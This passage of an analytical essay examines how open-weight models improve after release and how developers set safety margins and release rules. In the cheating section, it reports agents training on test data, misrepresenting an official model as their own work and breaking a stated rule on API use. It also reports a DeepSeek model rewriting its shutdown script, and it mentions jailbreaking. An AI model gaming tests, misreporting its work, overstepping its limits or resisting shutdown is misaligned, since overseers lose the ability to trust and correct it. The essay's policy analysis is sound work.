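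The agents that do the training can also improve after release. In the March tests, the open-weight GLM-4.7 ran in OpenCode, and the models it trained averaged no better than the untrained baseline of 7.5%. *TrainExplorer* lists the same GLM-4.7 at 33.4% with ANDES, a tool that helps an agent generate training data, an ability that the OpenCode result alone would not have revealed.

### Cheating on PostTrainBench

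Rank and colleagues used another language model to check the agents' code for cheating. If it caught cheating in a run, they gave that run the untrained model's score. In one set of runs, it flagged training on test material 23 times, across five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. In one case, it had copied test problems and changed only the function names. MiniMax M2.5 trained a model on the whole science test, repeated ten times. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model as its own work.

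Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's API. Hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the model's context window.

This is a practical problem for anyone who wants a better model and not just a higher score. A small company that asked an agent to improve its bug-fixing model could get back a model that had memorised the company's tests. To check for this, the company would need a second set of bugs that the agent had never seen.

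### Data, tests and skill

For many tasks, good tests are scarcer than computing power. All seven PostTrainBench tests are scored automatically, although two depend on another model's judgement. Lambert notes that developers now rely heavily on such model graders when no program can check an answer. If the grader makes a consistent mistake, reinforcement learning will teach the model being trained to exploit it. For laboratory work, the only conclusive test may be an experiment that takes weeks.

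Specialist data is also hard to get. The agents could download public collections of programming problems and function calls, but O'Brien and colleagues think a lack of suitable data may be the main obstacle to restoring hazardous knowledge of biology. A stronger model can write some of the missing examples, but only if it knows the subject and someone can recognise its errors.

Engineering skill is becoming easier to obtain, at least for small jobs. PostTrainBench covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters on one processor, and OpenRSI's 122-billion-parameter task would use about 2,000 times as many GPU-hours. In the March tests, many agents stopped well before their 10 hours were up, and nearly all relied on training with worked examples. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

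Researchers are now training agents specifically to post-train other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate large numbers of practice tasks in post-training, so that a model can learn the skill instead of depending on an elaborate scaffold. If this works well on open-weight models, people will be able to download an agent that can already fine-tune the others.

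## Whether later gains add risk when newer models keep appearing

Anyone who can improve a two-year-old model can usually use the same method on last month's model. This is why people who agree on how much a released model can improve still disagree on whether that improvement is a reason against releasing it.

### "Safe now, dangerous later"

One side argues that later gains add risk because a release is permanent. A developer tests a model, judges that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and publishes the weights. Training methods, teacher models and scaffolds then improve, and computation gets cheaper. If these changes eventually make the model dangerous, nobody can take it back. The developer decides only once, so it has to consider what the model could become as well as what it can do at release.

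Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They also reject the argument that nothing terrible has happened yet. Capabilities are rising fast, and a developer that waits for clear evidence of harm may get it only after releasing the model that causes the harm.

A reassuring test result can go out of date within months, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a July 2026 assessment of its cyber abilities by UK AISI / CAISI, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes as the same base with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot released the weights in November, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that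 the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed frontier model released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. The tests differ, so the two results don't measure the size of the gain.

### The argument from marginal risk

The other side judges a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the whole risk that comes with a level of capability, whatever else is available. If somebody found a way by 2028 to make a 2026 model dangerous, that person could instead download a 2028 model, which would do more as released and would respond to the same methods. Defenders would also have had two years to prepare. On this view, keeping the 2026 model private would have prevented very little.

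The history of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B supports this argument. Retraining made it much better at repairing software over 17 months, but the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B does better without any retraining. Someone who wanted a good coding agent would have no reason to choose the older model.

OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave "differential harm" more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because OpenAI could do so little after release. Differential harm is the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. The permanence of release thus led OpenAI to compare gpt-oss with competitors' models, whereas it leads Özcan and colleagues to consider the model's future.

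A new model may be an older one with more post-training, so the two are harder to separate than the argument suggests. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, noze reports. If a developer publishes its improved version, the older weights add little risk. They matter more if the developer keeps the improved version private or removes some of its capability before release. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. Someone with K3's weights could in principle repeat the training without that step, but few people could afford to because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

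### Three possible comparisons

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the same model with different reference points. Suppose a test scores how much a model helps with a dangerous task from 0 to 100, and experts consider anything above 60 unacceptable. A developer is about to publish a model that scores 50. The best open model already available scores 48, and the best hosted model scores 70. A year later, new methods have raised the published model's score to 62, but the best open model now scores 72 and the best hosted model scores 85.

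| Compared with | On release day | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| The best other open model | 2 points above | 10 points below |
| The best hosted model | 20 points below | 23 points below |
| The fixed limit of 60 | 10 points below | 2 points above |

Against other models, the published model has become less important. Against the fixed limit, it has become unacceptable. Some algebra shows why. If a new method adds g points to both an old model and a new one, the difference between them doesn't change:

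(P_new + g) − (P_old + g) = P_new − P_old.

A later gain of g reduces the distance to a fixed limit L from L − P to L − P − g. Later gains therefore matter a great deal to someone who judges models against a fixed limit, but they cancel out for someone who compares models with each other, as long as the gains are equal.

Further training can make an older model more capable than a newer one. *CyberFactory*'s retrained Qwen model, for example, overtook the newer GLM-5.2. The same training might have improved GLM-5.2 as well, but an attacker can only use versions that somebody has made. Comparing models only as released can therefore miss the risk added by retraining an older one.

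Justifying a release by comparing it with a hosted model has a different weakness, because the provider may later cut off access to the hosted model while the published weights stay available. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an adversary could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. But a provider can block a jailbreak after discovering it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or offer a model only to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview.

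### How small steps add up

Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large total gain. Suppose the limit is again 60 and the best open model scores 50. Six developers then publish models in turn, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. Because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, every developer can truthfully report adding only 2 points. Together they have added 12, and the last model scores 62, which is over the limit.

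Later improvements make models cross the limit sooner. If new training methods add 5 points to every model, the third release goes from 56 to 61 and crosses the limit by itself. Developers comparing models would still see steps of 2 points, so none of them would notice the crossing.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warned that developers should also consider absolute risk. Otherwise, a series of open releases could gradually raise capability to high or critical levels without any single clear jump.

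A supporter of marginal risk can reply that holding back one model in the sequence achieves little if the next developer publishes anyway. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. If developers release a model every two months, one that refuses to publish delays the crossing by two months at most. That delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

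The limit can also move. Suppose better defences raise it by 1 point with each release, while the models improve by 2 points. The first release to cross the limit is then the eleventh instead of the sixth, with a score of 72 against a limit of 71. If defences raise the limit as fast as the models improve, no release crosses it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on its general index from January 2023 to October 2025. Open models trailed by 3.5 months on average, though the true average could plausibly be between 1.1 and 5.3 months. The gap closed completely at one point in 2024.

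Epoch AI changed its method for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. The increase from about three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because it is smaller than the two-month difference between these two rules.

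Other estimates measure the lag only at an open model's release, as the age of the closed model it matches, which gives shorter lags. Suppose a new open model appears every four months and matches a closed model that is three months old at the time. Just before the next open release, that closed model is seven months old. The lag is three months on release days but averages five months over the whole period.

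*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measure how long open models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, instead names the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives an estimate for cyber abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute gives two more.

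| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | 3.4 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | General | 93 days |
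| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |

For GLM-5.2 alone, the general lag behind closed models is either 3.4 or 6 months, depending on the tests. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On the day GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, it scored 51 on the index yaroslavvb chose, while the leading closed model scored 60.

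Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tested models on unusual machine-learning tasks and found that no open model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. Epoch AI adds that closed developers do not always release their best models, which hides part of the gap.

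These estimates mostly use models as their developers released them, however, so the gap in effective capability could be smaller where outsiders have retrained an open model for a particular task.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months and treats this lag as some reassurance. If the closed models are safe and the open ones are not, people have six months to get warnings and help with preparation from the closed models. The essay treats human misuse as a greater concern. A steady lag doesn't limit the absolute level of danger. AISI found in December 2026 that the cyber gap had broadly held since July while open models had become more capable.

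### Whether defenders keep up

The marginal argument is strongest in software, because defenders can fix a flaw permanently. By the time an old model has been improved enough to find a flaw, a newer model may have already found it and the maintainers may have fixed it. The old model then helps attackers only against people who have not installed the fix.

Repairs can also help attackers. Developers of open-source programs often publish a correction in the source code before the updated program reaches users. An attacker can read the correction, work out what was wrong, and attack everyone still waiting for the update, which can be a lot of people. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published corrections into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

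Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. A few weeks later, after a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert still largely stands by it, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" was too mild a word, given the expensive period of repair ahead. Lambert adds that an attacker has to do more than find a flaw. In one of the Firefox attacks, for example, the attacker still has to get the victim to visit a prepared website.

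I think this counts against the most extreme predictions, but two months is a short trial, and attackers may keep a successful break-in quiet for longer. It also tests the effect of a strong new model appearing, which is slightly different from an old model slowly improving.

Defenders also differ in how quickly they can adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast. An old model that keeps improving may therefore add risk for a hospital with ten-year-old equipment even if a browser company can stay ahead of it.

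Two years of warning may not help much against biological threats, because new vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update. Wallace and colleagues expect that, at the current pace, even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level of risk, and they call for investment in making society more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

### Reasons to keep using an old model

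An old open model could still attract a criminal if it were cheaper, smaller or harder to monitor than the alternatives. Open models are often cheaper than hosted ones. The UK AI Security Institute compared the costs of pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An open model run on a private machine also leaves no record with a provider.

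But newer open models also have these advantages, including small size, so the advantages give nobody a reason to prefer an old model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics processor match the frontier within a year or less, so someone who needs a model that runs at home can replace it regularly.

An old model keeps an advantage in a few situations. People may know better how to fine-tune it, and Wallace and colleagues mention that their scores leave out ease of fine-tuning. Developers may also have filtered hazardous knowledge out of newer models. The marginal argument also assumes that developers will keep publishing better weights. If they stopped, the last published models would be the best available, and every later improvement to them would add to the risk.

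### Benefits and a single release

Later improvements also help researchers and defenders. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can adapt an open model and run it without sending data to anyone, and that no provider can change or withdraw it. After the attack on its systems, Hugging Face had to submit large numbers of real attack commands to a model for analysis. Willison reports that hosted models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

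This is good evidence for having capable open models, but it doesn't show whether a developer should publish the next one. If a new model adds little risk because similar models are already available, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. To be consistent, a developer that counts only the marginal risk of its release should also count only the marginal benefit. In the Hugging Face case, that benefit depends on how much worse the investigation would have gone with the best open model available before GLM-5.2.

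## Safety margins and rules for release

A developer that judges its model against a fixed limit has to allow for gains that nobody can measure yet. It can do this by leaving a safety margin between the capability it has measured and the level it considers unacceptable.

### From an uncertain gain to a decision

Suppose again that a test scores from 0 to 100 how much a model helps with a dangerous task, and that the limit is 60. A new model scores 45 in the form its developer plans to publish. Malicious fine-tuning by the developer's own team raises the score to 52. The team expects later training methods, teacher models and scaffolds to add another 4 to 12 points, for an eventual score between 56 and 64 from the same weights.

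The first score is 15 points below the limit, which looks comfortable. Tuning uses up 7 of those points and leaves 8, exactly the middle of the range for later gains. A simple rule is to publish only if

score after tuning + margin ≤ limit.

With a margin of 8, the model just passes. With a margin of 12, which covers the whole range, it fails. The developer could then publish only a model that scored 48 or less after tuning. A developer that skipped the tuning would need a margin of 19 above the first score to get the same protection, but it couldn't know that without doing the tuning.

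The right margin depends on the odds of crossing the limit and on the harm that would follow. Let B be the benefit of publishing, p the chance that the model eventually crosses the limit, and H the harm if it does. On average, publishing does more good than harm if

B > p × H.

The table assumes a benefit of 10, measured in the same unit as the harm, and shows how the answer changes with the team's beliefs about later gains.

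| Belief about later gains | Chance of passing 60 | Harm above which publishing is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains more likely, with the odds falling steadily to zero at 12 points | 25% | 40 |
| All gains from 4 to 12 points equally likely | 50% | 20 |
| Large gains more likely, with the odds rising steadily from zero at 4 points | 75% | 13 |

These figures compare publishing with doing nothing, but the developer could also host the model. Suppose hosting brings 7 of the 10 units of benefit, and the developer can withdraw the model before it does any harm. Publishing then adds 3 units of benefit, and a 50% chance of 6 units of harm is enough to cancel that gain.

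When the possible harm is very large, unlikely gains matter most. If crossing the limit would do 10,000 units of harm, a 1% chance of crossing it means an expected harm of 100 units, ten times the benefit. A range of 4 to 12 points that leaves out that 1% chance is then useless for the decision, even if it is accurate in ordinary cases.

The score of 52 is also an estimate. If the true score could be anywhere from 48 to 56, the range of final scores widens to 52 to 68. The chance of crossing the limit stays at about half, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the model could now end up as many as 8 points over instead of 4.

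### Buffers, margins and retesting

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 "safety buffer" was an early version of this idea. In the hypothetical model family used earlier, where ten times more compute adds 10 points, compute-equivalent gains of 5 to 20 times would add 7 to 13 points. A developer could calculate a margin this way only if it knew how scores on the dangerous task rise with compute.

METR's example protocol for testing dangerous abilities also included a safety margin for later improvements. The developer might improve the model before the next round of tests, or malicious or reckless outsiders might do so, particularly if they had stolen the weights.

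A model that its developer hosts needs a much smaller safety margin than one whose weights are published. Suppose new methods add one point a month to a model's test score. A company that hosts its model and retests it every three months needs a margin of three points, because it can restrict the model if the next test goes badly. Anyone can retest a published model, but the developer cannot withdraw it after a bad result, so the margin has to cover every gain for as long as the model matters. A company that hosts its model but protects the weights poorly may need the larger margin too.

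### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over an AI system. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, and gives each model a tier in each risk area. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore be in the top tier for cyberattacks alone.

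The tiers depend on how a model compares with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. The table follows the description in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
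| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

A red line is an outcome the developer considers unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L2, it also prefers protective measures that keep working after release and considers releasing the model in stages, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). DeepSeek's risk estimates must include how severe and likely a harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and the release's marginal and cumulative contribution.

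This arrangement handles the problem of small steps fairly well. In the earlier example, where six developers each improved on the previous model by 2 points, every release would fall into L2 or above under DeepSeek's rules. Each would then be analyzed against a fixed red line, even though its own improvement was small.

DeepSeek also tests every open-weight candidate without the filters it runs on its own servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model shortly before the policy came out and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

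However, switching off the filters does not change the weights. The model keeps any refusals it learned in training, which outsiders can remove, and it gains no new skills. None of these accounts describes a requirement to test a fine-tuned version. In the worked example, the model would score 45 in a test without filters, and the margin would have to cover the 7 points from tuning as well as the later gains.

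Whether a model is scored before or after tuning can change its tier. Suppose the strongest open model scores 48 and the best hosted one 70, as in the example of the three comparisons. A new model that scores 45 is in L1, and DeepSeek could publish it under its ordinary procedures. If the same model scores 52 after tuning, it would be in L2. A defender of the policy could answer that the strongest open model would also improve with tuning, so the new one still adds little. That holds if tuning improves both models about equally, but DeepSeek would have to tune both to find out.

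A margin is explicitly required only at L3. A model just below a red line therefore needs no documented margin as long as some hosted model is more capable. As hosted models improve, the score at which the requirement begins will rise, although the harm possible at a given score may not change.

DeepSeek puts no number on the margin. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analyses for top-tier models. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a margin of 2 points from one of 20. 程 says the whole industry still has to work out how to quantify the margin.

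DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product and operations as well as the safety, legal, policy and model teams. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases, but the committee still includes staff with an interest in releasing models. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) raises the question of what the company will choose when safety and commercial interests conflict. It also reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and shows screenshots of the page before and after the removal. The article gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek withdrew the policy or only the file.

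### Removing a capability instead

If DeepSeek considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Other Chinese developers are choosing to limit dangerous capabilities. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

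Removal lowers the score of the published version, but it only helps against a capable adversary if it also lowers the score after tuning. Suppose the developer in the worked example suppresses some cyber skills, and the published version's score falls from 45 to 38. If outsiders can restore those skills with a little training, the tuned score is still 52, and the removal has only made the test result more reassuring. A developer that relies on removal therefore has to repeat its malicious fine-tuning on the altered model, especially if it suppressed the skills after training instead of filtering the data beforehand.

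### Lower limits for open models

Concordia AI and Z.AI go further than DeepSeek on this point. In their framework, Tse and colleagues judge a hosted model by what it can do as its provider intends to run it, with monitoring and refusals in place, but an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do by fine-tuning it. In the worked example, the open-weight assessment therefore starts from 52.

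They sort releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the full weights. A model belongs there only if the risk remains broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues say that tampering tests give tighter upper bounds on what an outsider could extract. But these tests leave out methods that nobody has invented yet, so the developer needs a margin for later gains on top of the tuned score.

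The framework bases the limit on a combination of four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The limit can move because society's ability to withstand harm can change. Suppose the limit starts at 60 and better defences raise it by 2 points a year. The model in the worked example starts at 52 and gains 12 points. If it gains 4 points a year, it reaches 64 after three years, when the limit is 66, and stays below it throughout. If it gains all 12 points in the first year, it reaches 64 when the limit is only 62. The developer therefore needs to estimate how fast the gains will come as well as how large they will be.

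Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the four factors in a single overall judgement, without a separate test for each. This allows for differences between countries and kinds of harm, but two careful developers could disagree about the same model. Tse and colleagues accept that this will happen. They also note that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last, and they ask developers to report that uncertainty.

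Developers should also retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods, design, tools or manner of release. This would cover updates like Z.ai's move from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1, but not changes that other people make after the weights are released.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the developer some time to learn before making a decision it cannot reverse. Suppose the developer in the worked example hosts its model for six months and keeps testing it with each new method. If the score rises by 3 points to 55 and it now expects a further rise of only 1 to 5 points, the expected final score is 56 to 60 and the developer can publish. If the score rises by 7 points to 59, with the same further rise expected, the expected final score is 60 to 64 and the developer keeps the model hosted. In both cases the developer decides with a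 range half as wide as its original one.

Hosted fine-tuning could make this period more informative, because the developer would see what customers achieve with their own data. A few hundred teams will probably find improvements that the developer's own team missed, but the people the developer most worries about have good reason to avoid a service it can observe.

Thinking Machines describes a path of this kind, in which the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage and uses what it learns from one release to plan the next. The company considers both whether the model is safe and whether the people who must defend against misuse are ready. A model that it holds back today could become safe enough to publish later, without any change to its weights, if organisations patch their systems in the meantime.

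Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders prepare by working with capable models, but that every extension of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. The company sells fine-tuning of open models, so it has a commercial reason to believe that a safe path exists, and it says it has not fully worked out what that path is.

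Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best-known example so far. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and added an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

The two-week delay the company had announced for the weights is too short to show much about later gains, which usually take longer to appear. A short delay is a reasonable way to deal with abilities a model already has. A developer would probably have to wait months to estimate more precisely what others will add, and by then a competitor may have published something better.

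### European rules on testing and modification

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Providers must evaluate these models and test them adversarially, even if they publish the weights.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains what adequate testing involves. Companies that sign it agree to match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, for example by giving the model comparable scaffolds and tools. They also agree that, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they will include a safety margin for weak elicitation during the tests and for capability improvements afterward. The code therefore covers both the 7 points and the 4 to 12 points in the worked example, but companies choose the size of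 the margin.

In the same month, the European Commission published guidelines on modifying somebody else's model. A modifier becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the modifier doesn't know its training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

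Cursor would count as a provider of Composer 2 by a wide margin. If its own training used three times as much compute as training the Kimi base did, it used nine times the threshold amount.

Most modifications that matter for safety fall below the compute threshold. Typical fine-tuning and reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter each take less than 1% of the original compute, and even the reasoning training behind o1 probably used less than a third. The compute test is therefore a poor guide to which modifications make a model more dangerous, though it is a sensible way to identify companies that have in effect become model developers, and it spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork.

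The original developer is also easier to hold to its legal duties than someone who modifies the model. The developer is identifiable and has a budget and a reason to stay in the European market, whereas anyone can upload a fine-tuned model under a pseudonym. In practice, the developer's tests before release will often be the only ones that regulators can enforce.

### Objections to margins

Critics can fairly call any particular margin a guess, because the gains from further work vary too much for a single number to fit every case. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after SWE-Gym's training and allowed for another 12 points on SWE-bench Verified would have allowed far too little, because later projects added over 41 points. By contrast, METR's extra work on GPT-4 and OpenAI's cyber training of gpt-oss added little.

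A developer can still base its margin partly on what it knows about its own model. For example, it knows how thoroughly it has trained the model on agent tasks, so it can set a wider margin where it has done little. It cannot know when the next new method will arrive. But leaving out the margin means guessing that later gains will be zero, which the evidence contradicts more clearly than any other guess.

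Cautious margins also keep useful models private. Suppose a model scores 49 after tuning and the developer insists on a margin of 12. The total of 61 is over the limit of 60, so the developer doesn't publish the model. If all gains from 4 to 12 points are equally likely, the model had a seven in eight chance of never crossing the limit. People who would have run it on their own machines lose that option, which Hugging Face's investigators would also have lost without GLM-5.2.

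Safety margins add up when a developer is cautious at several stages. It might assume an unusually skilled adversary and the largest plausible gain after release, then also lower the limit from 60 to 55. Each choice is defensible, but in the worked example they would together rule out any model that scores above 36 at release. It is better to estimate each step as accurately as possible and add a single margin at the end, where others can see how large it is.

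A developer also learns only after release whether its margin was wide enough. DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its released models and collect problem reports from users. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring the modified versions that people host publicly, sharing warnings between companies, and using abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what people are probably doing with downloaded ones. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, they can recommend only measures for others to take.

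Monitoring a released model can improve the developer's next release decision if the developer recorded how much it expected the model to improve. If it expected a gain of 4 to 12 points and community fine-tunes added 15 within a year, its next model needs a wider margin. The first model, now scoring 67, remains available to anyone. Even a careful record will tend to understate the gains, because people who improve a model for a harmful purpose have no reason to publish their scores.
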